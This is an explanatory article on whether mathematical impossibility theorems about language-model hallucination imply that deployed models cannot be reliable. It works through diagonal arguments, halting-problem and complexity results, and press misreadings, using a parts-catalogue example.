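# What impossibility theorems about hallucination show, and do not show, about deployed language models

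## What "hallucination" and "reliable" mean in the theorems and in practice

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that takes text as input and produces text in reply. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. These models sometimes produce false statements, usually called hallucinations, that are as fluent as true ones. Since 2024, several groups of computer scientists have published theorems stating that no choice of design or data can completely rid a language model of hallucination. People now often cite these theorems as proof that nobody can make a deployed model reliable.

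Whether that follows depends on what "hallucination" and "reliable" mean. The most quoted theorems concern the whole range of questions anyone could define. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot will give customers the right prices is concerned with a much narrower range.

### Confident falsehoods

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), written for general readers, describes hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In the underlying research paper of the same title, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

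A hallucination in this sense is a false output that looks right and comes without a warning. Gibberish does not qualify, and a guess that the model labels as a guess hardly does. This definition is useful to users but awkward to work with mathematically. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the word is hard to define when, for instance, one response contains several vague claims. They do their mathematics on an abstract set of errors instead.

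### Models and correct answers as functions

To prove something about all language models, theorists ignore how a model works inside and consider only which output it gives for each input. Let $S$ be the set of all finite strings of characters. A language model is a map $h$ from $S$ to $S$ that gives one output string $h(s)$ for each input string $s$. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, but fixing the random numbers makes a chatbot a map of this kind too.

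A second map, the ground truth function $f$, defines correctness by assigning each input its correct output. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) allows exactly one correct output for each input. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) allows a set of acceptable outputs, which fits ordinary language better, since most questions have many good answers that are worded differently. A formal hallucination is any mismatch between the model's output and the ground truth function, whatever its cause and however rare.

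The formal definition of hallucination does not depend on how plausible or confident an output is. A typing error in a product name counts as a hallucination, and so does a hesitant wrong guess, or a good answer if the ground truth function permits only some other wording. "I don't know" is an error unless the person who specified the ground truth included it among the acceptable outputs. Suzuki and colleagues use this freedom for questions that have no yes-or-no answer, such as whether the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets, is true. They accept the reply that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it.

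Both papers also require the model to be computable. A function is computable if some program calculates its value for every input in a finite number of steps, however much time or memory that takes. The choice of machine or programming language makes no difference. Any model that runs on a computer and always finishes its answer meets the condition. Most functions from strings to strings are not computable, because programs are finite strings and can all be put in a numbered list, but there are too many functions for any such list. Xu and colleagues also require the ground truth function to be computable, so their result concerns questions that some program could answer correctly.

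### A definition without degrees

Xu and colleagues apply the word "hallucinating" to a model together with its whole training history. Write $h^{[i]}$ for the state of the model after $i$ training examples, where each example pairs an input with its correct output. The model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if

$$\forall i\ \exists s:\ h^{[i]}(s) \neq f(s),$$

that is, if every one of its training states errs on at least one input. To escape the label, training has to reach some state that is right on every string in $S$, and there are infinitely many strings.

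The definition is oddly lenient in one respect. A company could deploy an early state full of mistakes, and the model would still not count as hallucinating if further training would have led to a perfect one. But it matters far more in practice that the definition is also severe, since a model that never reaches a perfect state counts as hallucinating however rare its mistakes are. Suppose one such model answers one in a trillion questions wrongly and another answers half of them wrongly. At a million questions a day, the first would make a mistake about once in 2,700 years and the second would make half a million mistakes a day, but the definition doesn't distinguish between them.

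Xu and colleagues anticipate part of this complaint. They write that someone might call a single error negligible, so they prove a stronger version in which the errors fall on infinitely many inputs. The stronger version still doesn't establish how often errors occur because, as Suzuki and colleagues point out, infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability.

"One in a trillion" has a meaning only once somebody specifies where the questions come from. That specification is the input distribution, $\mu$: the probabilities with which the different inputs reach the system. (It cannot treat all strings alike, since infinitely many equal probabilities do not add up to one.) The error rate is the probability that the output is wrong when the input comes from this distribution:

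$$\mathrm{err} = \Pr_{s \sim \mu}\left[h(s) \neq f(s)\right].$$

For models that choose their words at random, Kalai and colleagues weight each wrong response by the probability of the question and the probability that the model gives that response.

"Reliable" can mean either per-function reliability or universal competence. Per-function reliability is a low error rate on one specified function, for inputs from a specified source. The acceptable rate depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues remark that inventing an expansion for an acronym is less serious than giving the wrong capacity limit for a lift. Universal competence is correctness on every input of every function in a very large class, such as all computable functions. Xu and colleagues ask about universal competence. Their "fundamental question" is whether one fixed training procedure could, for every ground truth function, reach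 some error-free state.

### Four claims under one sentence

"Language models must hallucinate" can mean at least four things. In the table below, $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there is", $h_0$ is one particular model, $f_0$ is one particular function, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest error rate the user will tolerate. The table omits training states.

| Name | In words | In symbols |
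|---|---|---|
| A function for each model | For every model there is some function that it gets wrong | $\forall h\ \exists f\ \exists s:\ h(s) \neq f(s)$ |
| One function for all models | There is one function that every model gets wrong | $\exists f\ \forall h\ \exists s:\ h(s) \neq f(s)$ |
| Some error | A given model errs somewhere on a given function | $\exists s:\ h_0(s) \neq f_0(s)$ |
| Frequent error | A given model errs often on a given function | $\Pr_{s \sim \mu}[h_0(s) \neq f_0(s)] > \varepsilon$ |

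A manufacturer might use an assistant built on a language model to tell customers the thread diameter of each of the 40,000 parts in its catalogue. The input is a part number. The ground truth function returns the diameter printed in the catalogue for each listed part number, and "not in the catalogue" for any other string.

**A function for each model.** It is easy to find a function that an assistant gets wrong if the assistant never changes. Suppose it answers "8 mm" for part 7731. It is then wrong about a second, imaginary catalogue that is identical except that part 7731 measures 9 mm, even though nobody makes such a part. Xu and colleagues prove the harder result that there is a function the model gets wrong in every training state, including those reached by training on that function. They construct the function from the model's own outputs, and they note that it differs from model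 to model.

Some training procedures can learn any finite catalogue without error. One example is a procedure that stores every example it sees and answers "not in the catalogue" to everything else. It makes no errors once its examples have covered every entry, which here means all 40,000 parts. The theorem applies to this procedure too, so there is some function on which it makes errors however many examples it sees, but that function must have infinitely many entries.

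**One function for all models.** Here the function is fixed first, and every model must err on it. This is a stronger claim than that each model errs on some function, which may differ from model to model. For every customer of the manufacturer, there is surely a part that the customer has never bought, but it does not follow that there is a part nobody has bought. Suzuki and colleagues prove that there is a single function on which every computable model errs for infinitely many inputs, and they name the changed order as one of their improvements on Xu and colleagues.

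No program can give acceptable answers for such a function on every input, because a program that did would itself be a language model under Suzuki and colleagues' definition, and it would make no errors. The parts catalogue therefore cannot be such a function, since a look-up table reproduces it. Xu and colleagues also prove an intermediate result. For any collection of models that a program can list one after another, there is a single computable function on which every model in the collection makes errors. One such collection contains every model that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Looking up a part number is quick, so the look-up program belongs to this collection, and the catalogue cannot be the function on which all its models err.

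Whether the assistant makes any errors on the real catalogue depends only on that assistant and that catalogue, not on whether other functions would defeat it. For the listed parts, an engineer could find out by asking all 40,000 questions. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that makes no errors by construction, because it combines a database of fixed questions with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. An assistant built on a neural network probably does err on at least one of the strings a customer could conceivably type. That is a fairly safe engineering judgement, but it does not follow from the theorems.

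**Frequent error.** Suppose the engineer finds that the assistant gives wrong diameters for 400 of the 40,000 parts. If customers ask only about listed parts, and about each equally often, the error rate is 1 per cent. If the 400 are discontinued parts that attract one question in ten thousand, it is 0.01 per cent. If they are this year's new products and attract three questions in ten, it is 30 per cent. The assistant gets the same 400 diameters wrong in all three cases, so the error rate depends on the input distribution as well as the list of mistakes. A manufacturer needs this rate to decide whether to put the assistant online, and no statement about all models and all functions provides it.

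### "Mathematically inevitable"

The shift from one claim to another began in the research itself. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world of computable functions is part of the real world, and conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real models. That conclusion holds if it means that each real model gets some function wrong. They then say it follows directly that no one can leave a safety-critical decision to a language model without external aids such as a knowledge base or human control. This may well be good advice, but it concerns particular tasks, and the theorem doesn't give an error rate for any of them. The paper does contain the needed qualifications. Its practical conclusion is about models used "as general problem solvers". Xu and colleagues also list as a limitation that the paper does not account for errors on problems within a model's computational capabilities,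 and looking up a thread diameter is one of those problems.

Press coverage left out most of this. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* brought the proof to a general audience in the spring of 2024. The three researchers told the magazine that for any model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn", which keeps the function dependent on the model, but the headline omitted that dependence. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, objected in the same article that the argument was too broad to explain why specific errors happen, and added that models also fail on simple requests. The headline of Nature's *AI hallucinations can’t be stopped*, a news feature of 21 January 2025, was just as categorical, though the rest of it mentioned techniques for limiting the damage.

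In a statement dated 5 September 2025, OpenAI listed "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, arguing that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. On 18 September, the trade publication Computerworld attributed the opposite view to OpenAI in the headline "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws". A library guide at Illinois Tech cites that article and says that hallucinations are now known to be inevitable.

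OpenAI sells language models and has an interest in the answer, but the headline did reverse what its source says, probably for two reasons. First, OpenAI says that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. A reader who counts every unanswered question as a hallucination will take this as an admission that hallucinations are inevitable. Second, the paper by Kalai and colleagues proves a lower bound on errors. The bound applies to base models, which have learned from text but have had no further training to follow instructions or decline questions. It rests on statistics and does not use the argument by which Xu and colleagues construct a function to defeat each model.

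## Why every model fails on some function

Xu and colleagues prove their main theorems with a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor used in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A diagonal argument starts from a list of candidates and builds an object that differs from each of them in at least one place, so it cannot be on the list. Here the candidates are language models, and the object is a ground truth function built so that every model on the list gives a wrong answer for at least one input.

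### Three models and three inputs

Suppose there are only three models and three inputs, and every answer is a whole number. The table gives each model's answers, with the diagonal in bold.

| | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 3 | 7 |
| Model 1 | 5 | **2** | 7 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 3 | **6** |
| Hostile function $f$ | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Adding one to each answer on the diagonal gives the function $f$ in the bottom row. Model 0 answers 4 to $s_0$, so $f(s_0)$ is 5 and Model 0 is wrong there. Likewise, Model 1 is wrong about $s_1$ and Model 2 about $s_2$. The models agree with $f$ everywhere else, but the argument guarantees only one error per model.

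The content of the inputs doesn't matter. If $s_0$ is "How many legs does a horse have?", Model 0's answer of 4 is true, but it still counts as a formal hallucination because the correct output under $f$ is 5.

The same rule works for infinite lists. Write $\hat{h}_k$ for entry $k$ in the list of models and $s_k$ for entry $k$ in a list of all strings. Then

$$f(s_k) = \Delta\big(\hat{h}_k(s_k)\big),$$

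where $\Delta$ is any program that returns a string different from the one it receives, such as the next string in the list.

### Adding the training states

Theorem 1 applies to collections of models that a program can list, known as computably enumerable sets. For any such collection, there is a single computable function on which every model fails in every training state.

Training makes the list harder to write down. Model $h_i$ has a state for every number of training examples, so the states fill a grid that is infinite in two directions. Xu and colleagues arrange the grid in a single line by giving the state of model $i$ after $j$ examples the number

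$$k = \frac{(i+j)(i+j+1)}{2} + j.$$

The line starts with the untrained Model 0, then the untrained Model 1, then Model 0 after one example, then the untrained Model 2. Every state appears somewhere in the line, so we can apply the diagonal rule to each state in turn, as before.

The construction seems circular, because the states depend on training examples from $f$, and $f$ depends on the states. The published proof does not address this. The order of construction resolves it, as long as the examples arrive in the order $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$, as they do in the paper's training procedure. A state that has seen $j$ examples depends only on the values of $f$ for the first $j$ inputs. Its number $k$ is at least $j$, so those values are already settled when the construction reaches $f(s_k)$, and the contradiction falls on an input that the state has not seen.

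The function is computable because a program can find $f(s_k)$ by producing the list up to entry $k$, running that state on $s_k$ and changing the answer. This requires a program that produces the list, and no program can list all computable models. If one could, $f$ would be computable and would therefore be on the list, say as model $k$, so it would have to differ from itself on $s_k$.

Theorem 1 therefore covers large families, such as all models that run in polynomial time, but it cannot cover every computable model at once. Suzuki and colleagues define a single function on which every model fails, but they derive it from a list that exists mathematically and that no program can produce, so the function is not computable.

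### From one error to infinitely many

Theorem 2 strengthens Theorem 1 by showing that every state gives wrong answers on infinitely many inputs. Xu and colleagues choose $f(s_k)$ to differ from the answers of all states numbered 0 to $k$, whereas in Theorem 1 it had to differ only from the answer of state $k$.

In the table, one way to do this is to add one to the largest of the answers to be avoided. The value for $s_0$ is still 5. The value for $s_1$ must differ from Model 0's 3 and Model 1's 2, so it becomes 4. The value for $s_2$ must differ from 7, 7 and 6, so it becomes 8. Model 0 is then wrong about all three inputs, and Model 1 is wrong about $s_1$ and $s_2$. Model 2 is also wrong about $s_1$, though the construction does not guarantee this. In the infinite list, state $k$ is wrong about $s_k and every input after it. This is a stronger result than infinitely many errors, because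 it means that each state is right about at most finitely many inputs of this function.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, present versions of both theorems and conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". Their proof of the second theorem contains a slip. For each input $s_k$, they choose which model to contradict by taking the remainder when $k$ is divided by $k+1$, which is always $k$. Their function is therefore guaranteed to contradict Model $k$ only on $s_k$, so the proof establishes only Theorem 1.

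The slip is easy to repair by going through the models in the order 0, then 0 and 1, then 0, 1 and 2, and so on, so that each model comes up infinitely often. Each model's guaranteed errors then become rarer as the inputs go on. The repaired function contradicts Model 0 on 100 of the first 5,000 inputs, but on only 1,000 of the first 500,000.

In Xu and colleagues' construction, "pervasive" fairly describes what happens on the hostile function. That description does not carry over to any other function, and nobody has a practical reason to compute this one. In their introduction, Mohsin and colleagues say more carefully that no computable model can be "universally correct over open-ended queries", which does follow from the theorem.

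### One model and its own function

A single model is a list with one member. Applying Theorems 1 and 2 to that list gives Theorem 3: for every computable model, there is a computable function on which all its training states err, and one on which they all err infinitely often. The model does not have to belong to a family that a program can list, but the function depends on the model.

By Corollary 1, no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating. If one could, then for every computable function it would have some training state without errors, which Theorem 3 rules out. The same holds for a model that reasons step by step, checks its drafts or takes a vote among several copies. The whole system is still one computable map from strings to strings, so there is some computable function on which it makes errors in every training state.

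The corollary concerns eliminating errors on all functions, so self-correction may still remove every error on a particular one. Xu and colleagues accept that prompting works for specific tasks, because it can steer a model towards an easier method. Their example is the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, each the sum of the two before it), which take exponential time to compute by one method and linear time by another. They also write that a larger polynomial-time model may eliminate hallucination on functions computable in polynomial time, which would include the parts catalogue.

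Nor is the hostile function beyond the reach of every model. It is computable, so some program gets it right on every input. One such program simulates the training of the defeated model $h$ and changes the relevant answers. Under the paper's definition that program is itself a language model, and it makes no errors on the function that defeats $h$. For computable functions, two statements are therefore true together:

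$$\forall h\ \exists f:\ h \text{ fails on } f \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall f\ \exists h:\ h \text{ is always right on } f.$$

None of the three theorems identifies a task that no model can learn.

### Is the formal world part of the real one?

Xu and colleagues apply their theorems to deployed systems by arguing that the formal world is part of the real world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) argues similarly that because real models are a subset of the computable ones, the inevitability of hallucination extends directly to practical applications.

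Half of this comparison is right, since every deployed model is a computable map and therefore has a hostile function. The other half is the problem. Xu and colleagues define a separate formal world for each ground truth function, consisting of every input paired with its correct output. A given model must fail in the world of its own hostile function, where the "correct" outputs may be false in the real world, such as that a horse has five legs. When they discuss models that decline some questions, they state the result more exactly, writing that a model that answers any unseen questions "will hallucinate in some formal world".

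A defender of the step could correctly reply that a hostile function need not contradict known facts. The function $f$ can give the true answer to every question anyone has ever asked, which is a finite collection, and contradict the model only on strings that begin with a longer run of x's than anyone has ever typed. There are infinitely many such strings, so the diagonal argument still works and the model still fails on $f$. But all the guaranteed errors fall on strings that nobody has a reason to type, so a user might never see one.

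Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, suggest a prompt that people could type, asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate. Whatever sentence the model produces fails the request, and they count a refusal as a failure too. The prompt fits their theorem poorly because its wording rules out every output of the model, whereas in the theorem every input has acceptable outputs that some other program could supply. A model that replies that it cannot meet the request fails the task without stating anything false.

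This version of the diagonal argument also uses an odd standard of truth. On input $s_i$, every string counts as correct, even gibberish, except the one to which model $i$ assigns the highest probability. The theorem guarantees only that the model gives this incorrect answer with a probability of at least one divided by the number of possible outputs. For a system that writes whole paragraphs, that lower bound is practically zero.

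Xu and colleagues claim less in the later pages of their paper than in its abstract. They concede that a deterministic ground truth gives little insight into probabilities, that computational limits are only one of many causes of hallucination, and that imperfect training data can cause errors on easy tasks. They also say that Theorem 3 does not apply to models that receive external knowledge. In an appendix, they accept occasional mistakes where speed matters more than precision, and they expect that developers may be able to control the severity of hallucination in many applications. Their open problems include how to quantify the risk on real-world tasks and which of those tasks a model can provably handle without hallucinating, and the manufacturer with the parts catalogue needs answers to both.

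In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) likewise describes his impossibility result as a worst-case theorem about input-output functions, and adds that it does not estimate how often deployed models hallucinate.

### Systems with a maximum input length

Every deployed model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. For one version of GPT-4 that Xu and colleagues tested, the limit was 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with such a limit can receive a huge but finite number of different inputs.

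The diagonal argument fails for bounded inputs, because it needs a new input for every training state. If there are only $N$ possible inputs, the memorising procedure that can learn any parts catalogue can learn any function, because it is right about every input once it has stored all $N$ examples. This changes the answer to the paper's "fundamental question", since one fixed procedure reaches an error-free state for every ground truth function.

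This objection is mathematically decisive but of little use to an engineer. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are about $10^{143}$ strings of 100 characters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could store a table with an entry for each. Suzuki and colleagues use a memorising procedure of this kind in one of their proofs. The number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the length of the inputs, and they stress that it is a tool for the proof, not for deployment.

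Mohsin and colleagues also give a counting argument that holds for bounded inputs. There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ strings of 20 binary digits, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ functions that assign yes or no to every such string. Fewer than $2^{1{,}000{,}001}$ programs are at most a million bits long, so programs of that size can compute fewer than one in $2^{48{,}575}$ of these functions. The same argument applies to a bigger model if the inputs are longer.

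This is a real limit on finite systems, and a better reason than the diagonal argument for doubting that any buildable model could be right about everything. But again, it does not show that a model must fail at a particular task. Nearly all the functions counted are tables without any pattern, and a model fails on them because it has no room to store a million unrelated answers, whereas the diameters of 40,000 parts fit easily into a megabyte.

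### What a model can learn exactly

The appendix to the paper by Xu and colleagues contains a positive result, Theorem E3, which few of the people who quote the paper mention. For any class of functions that a program can list, where each function gives an output for every input, some model can learn every function in the class exactly. After a finite number of examples of any one of these functions, the model makes no errors on any input, including the infinitely many it has not seen.

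Xu and colleagues adapt the theorem from work by E. Mark Gold (1967) and by Jānis Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds (1972), and leave out the proof. The idea is that the model keeps the list of functions and always answers with the earliest one that fits all the examples so far.

Suppose the list begins with $n$, $2n$ and $n^2$, and the true function is $n^2$. The first example, 0 goes to 0, fits all three, so the model uses $n$. The second, 1 goes to 1, eliminates $2n$, but $n$ still fits. The third, 2 goes to 4, eliminates $n$. From then on the model uses $n^2$ and is right about every number.

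The same thing happens with any list. Only finitely many functions come before the true one, and each of them either duplicates it or gives a different output on some input. Once the examples include such an input for each function that differs, the model has settled on the true function or a duplicate of it.

This does not contradict Theorem 3, because no program can list all the computable functions. The enumerating model also has a hostile function, but that function is not on its list. Theorem E2, also in the appendix, shows that the functions a given model can learn exactly always belong to a class that a program can list. This is because each finite set of training examples produces one state, each state is right everywhere on only one function, and a program can go through all the finite training sets.

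Theorem 1 shows that there is a function on which all polynomial-time models make errors. Theorem E3 shows that one training procedure can learn every polynomial-time function exactly. These results are consistent because the function in Theorem 1 takes longer than polynomial time to compute.

Theorem E3 also has weaknesses as a guide to practice. It puts no useful limit on the number of examples needed, and the enumerating model gets no signal when it has reached the right function, since a later example might always eliminate its current choice. Somebody also has to know beforehand that the true function is on the list. Suzuki and colleagues object to assumptions of this kind because nobody can guarantee that the truth about the world is even computable. Their objection matters for a system that has to answer any question, but not for the parts catalogue, which is finite.

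The existence of a successful learner also does not guarantee that a particular product will succeed. Imamura notes that some branches of mathematics, such as the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, have an algorithm that can settle every question, but its existence does not show whether a deployed model will answer correctly. Xu and colleagues tested five models between December 2023 and May 2024 on a simpler function that Theorem E3 covers, returning the fifth character of a string. All five failed when the strings were 256 characters long.

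## Hard and undecidable problems on which models must err

The diagonal argument uses functions constructed to make models err, whose values nobody needs, but other results cover tasks that people might actually set, such as predicting whether a program will ever stop. On some of these tasks, every possible program makes mistakes, and on others, every program that has to answer quickly makes mistakes, although part of the evidence for the second claim depends on an unproved conjecture.

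### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 stops, while one that keeps adding one to a counter, with no exit condition, runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem correctly in every case. His proof is a diagonal argument. Given any supposed halting checker, one can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

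Shi and colleagues derive a theorem about hallucination from the undecidability of the halting problem. They use the true answers, "halts" or "doesn't halt", as the ground truth function and conclude that every standard language model errs on infinitely many inputs. If a model made only finitely many errors, a look-up table could correct them, and the corrected model would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same function works for every such model, and programmers had good reason to care about it long before language models existed.

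The halting problem is undecidable as an infinite family of questions, which does not put any particular program beyond every model. A given program either halts or doesn't, so either a model that always answers "halts" or one that always answers "doesn't halt" is right about it. Many programs are easy to judge, since one without loops or similar repetition always halts. Others are very hard. A few lines of code can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. This program halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, which has been an open question since 1742.

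Imamura notes that this limit applies to any computable system that has to answer yes or no, whether neural, symbolic or rule-based, and treats it as a standard consequence of the work of Turing and Alonzo Church. People have no general method for solving the halting problem either. Suzuki and colleagues remark that computers have been very useful even though there are uncountably many functions they cannot compute.

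### From halting to hallucination

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, use the halting problem for a much broader claim. They argue that every stage of a model's work has a non-zero probability of producing a hallucination, and that no design, data or fact-checking can change this. Their argument about the generation of text has four steps:

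1. A language model can simulate any program, so no general procedure can predict whether a model's output will ever end.
2. A model therefore cannot know how long its answer will be, or what the answer will be.
3. Since the model cannot check its answer in advance, it can generate anything at all.
4. "Anything at all" includes false statements.

The first step is right for an idealised model that may generate text forever. In practice, as Xu and colleagues describe, generation stops at a special end marker or after a fixed number of steps, and such a limit on steps ensures that every output ends.

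The third step fails even for the idealised model. A system could simulate any program it receives and print "2 + 2 = 4" after each simulated step. Everything it prints would be true, even though no algorithm can predict in general whether its output will end, because that would solve the halting problem.

Banerjee and colleagues reason similarly about retrieval, or finding the right fact in a large body of data. They model it as deciding whether a program accepts one particular string and no other, with the amount of data tending to infinity. The published proof has a gap because it does not account for programs that accept the right string along with others. This is easy to fix by first altering the program to reject every other string, as the paper does in a later proof. But the repaired proof shows only that no general method can check every possible retrieval program. A particular program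 searching for part 7731 in the manufacturer's catalogue still finishes after at most 40,000 comparisons.

To illustrate their claims, they asked commercial models to write a five-word sentence, put a remark before it saying that five words were left, then another before that saying ten were left, and so on until no more remarks were possible. Another remark can always be added at the front, so a complete answer would have no beginning. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all failed, as any human writer would. Suzuki and colleagues exclude from their theory any input that has no acceptable output, because failure on such inputs is trivial. A sensible ground truth function would accept the reply that the request is impossible.

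Surveys of the field have since repeated the argument. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) cites Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and concludes that there will always be propositions of indeterminable truth, "inevitably leading to hallucinations". This mixes two meanings of "undecidable". A single statement, such as the continuum hypothesis, is undecidable if a set of axioms neither proves nor refutes it, and a model can correctly report that. A family of questions is undecidable if no program answers all of them correctly. A model does not have to assert something false in either case, unless it has to give a definite answer every time.

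### Problems that take too long

Xu and colleagues assume that all existing language models run in polynomial time. If so, every one of them must err on some inputs of any task that needs more time than that, even if the task is computable. They list several such tasks, including some on which slower models would also err. In the table, $n$ is the size of the problem and $c$ is a positive constant.

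| Task | Models that must err | Reason | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all strings of length $n$ over two letters | Polynomial-time | The list has $2^n$ entries | None |
| Subset sum: does some selection from $n$ whole numbers add up to a given total? | Polynomial-time | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Boolean satisfiability: can some choice of true and false for $n$ variables make a formula true? | Polynomial-time | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
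| Propositional entailment: does one such formula follow from another? | Polynomial-time | co-NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Presburger arithmetic: is a statement about whole numbers, addition and order provable? | Polynomial-time and exponential-time | Needs at least $2^{2^{cn}}$ steps | None |
| First-order entailment: does a conclusion follow from premises that may contain "every" and "some"? | All computable | Undecidable | None |

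P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Satisfiability belongs to NP because, although a formula with 30 variables has about a billion possible assignments, testing any one of them is quick. It is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. For propositional entailment, a "no" is quick to check. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for satisfiability or proved that none exists, but most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP. If P equals NP, the guarantee of error no longer holds for subset sum, satisfiability and propositional entailment, but it still holds for the other three tasks.

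First-order entailment resembles the halting problem. If the conclusion follows from the premises, a search through all possible proofs will eventually find one, but if it does not follow, the search may never end. Because the ground truth function is not computable, Xu and colleagues' theorems do not cover this problem.

They also list the task of learning every computable ranking. A model sees how the first $2n$ items compare with one another and then has to compare the next two. The proof then defines the ranking to contradict the model's answer. The model fails because the examples do not determine how the next two items compare, even though that comparison may be trivial to compute.

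### Hard cases and ordinary cases

All these bounds concern the worst case. If P differs from NP, every polynomial-time model gives wrong answers for infinitely many formulas, but this doesn't show which formulas they are or how often anyone needs to solve them.

Suppose the parts manufacturer wants to know whether some selection from 100 crates weighs exactly 20,000 kg. This is a subset-sum problem with about $10^{30}$ possible selections, but a program does not have to try them all. If every crate weighs a whole number of kilograms, the program can keep a record of which totals up to 20,000 are possible with the crates so far, and update it once for each crate. That takes about two million steps, which a laptop can do in a moment. The method becomes slow only if the weights have so many digits that the record becomes enormous.

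Satisfiability is similar. Every known general method takes exponential time on some formulas, but if each condition in a formula involves only two variables, there is a polynomial-time method that always works. Chip designers also routinely run programs called SAT solvers on formulas with many thousands of variables. A language model might do badly on either kind of problem, but the cause would have to be the model rather than the problem, because ordinary software can handle both.

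Where the bounds apply, they limit people and other software as well as language models. A person who wrote down one string per second would need 34 years to list every string of length 30 over a two-letter alphabet. Developers of software for timetables and delivery routes have always faced problems of this kind, and they accept good answers in place of perfect ones.

### Listing 128 strings

In their 2023 and 2024 tests, Xu and colleagues also gave the same five models the listing task, which was to write out all strings of a given length over the letters a and b, or over a, b and c. The prompt told the models to answer directly, without a script or an approximation. Each model had three attempts at each task and passed if any attempt contained all the right strings and no wrong ones, even if some strings were repeated.

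| Model | Longest length passed, two letters (tested to 7) | Longest length passed, three letters (tested to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters, compressed | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | 6 | 5 |

Every model failed to list all the strings of length 7 that can be made from two letters, where the full answer has 128 strings, or 896 characters. Xu and colleagues call this consistent with their table of hard problems, though they are surprised that the models failed on such short answers.

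The exponential bound cannot explain a failure at length 7 because it is asymptotic. It describes how the work grows as $n$ increases without limit, and it does not settle what happens at any particular $n$. A program that takes $n^4$ steps runs in polynomial time, and at length 7 its 2,401 steps are enough to write the list's 896 characters. From length 10 on it has too few steps, starting with 10,000 steps for 10,240 characters. Programs with a higher power of $n$ reach that point later.

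If each string takes at least one token, the complete list no longer fits in GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000-token context window at length 17, where it has 131,072 strings. The model failed at length 7, well below that limit.

Other details of the results also point away from complexity. GPT-4 Turbo passed the three-letter task at length 5, which requires 243 strings and 1,215 characters, a longer list than the one on which it failed. It then failed the same task when the researchers replaced a, b and c with x, y and z, although the amount of computation was unchanged. Presumably the models failed to track which strings they had already written. A script of a few lines would have produced every list in the experiment without error, but the prompt did not allow one. The five models are now several generations old, so the lengths at which they failed are a poor guide to current products.

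A second experiment on the same models is weak evidence for the same reason. The models saw examples of a ranking and had to judge further comparisons. All five failed, even though a model needed only one fully correct run out of three to pass. But the ranking was very easy to compute, since it was the ordinary order of binary numbers with letters in place of digits. The theorem about rankings requires a ranking built to contradict the model.

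### How much a model can compute before it answers

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, try to derive a limit from how language models work. Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network that performs a fixed number of operations on an input of a given length, however hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka put this number at roughly $N^2 \cdot d$, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the input and $d$ is how many numbers represent each token. In their test, a small Llama model performed the same 109,243,372,873 operations on every input of 17 tokens. They conclude that if a prompt contains a task of complexity $n^3$ or higher, with $n$ smaller than $N$, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response".

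The paper's proof relies on a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, which shows that some problems can be solved in a larger amount of time but not in a smaller one. The theorem doesn't show that any given task is one of these problems, and two of the paper's examples are not convincing. One is multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the school method, which takes about $n^3$ steps, or a million for $n = 100$. But the prompt has to contain all 20,000 numbers in the two matrices, so $N^2$ is at least 400 million, even before it is multiplied by $d$.

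The other example is verifying that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Sikka and Sikka count about $10^{17}$ routes to compare. They exclude heuristics and approximations, but an exact method published in 1962 uses neither and takes roughly 420 million steps. That is less than one per cent of the operations that the small Llama model performs on 17 tokens. The model therefore performs enough operations for this method, although that does not show that it could find the shortest route.

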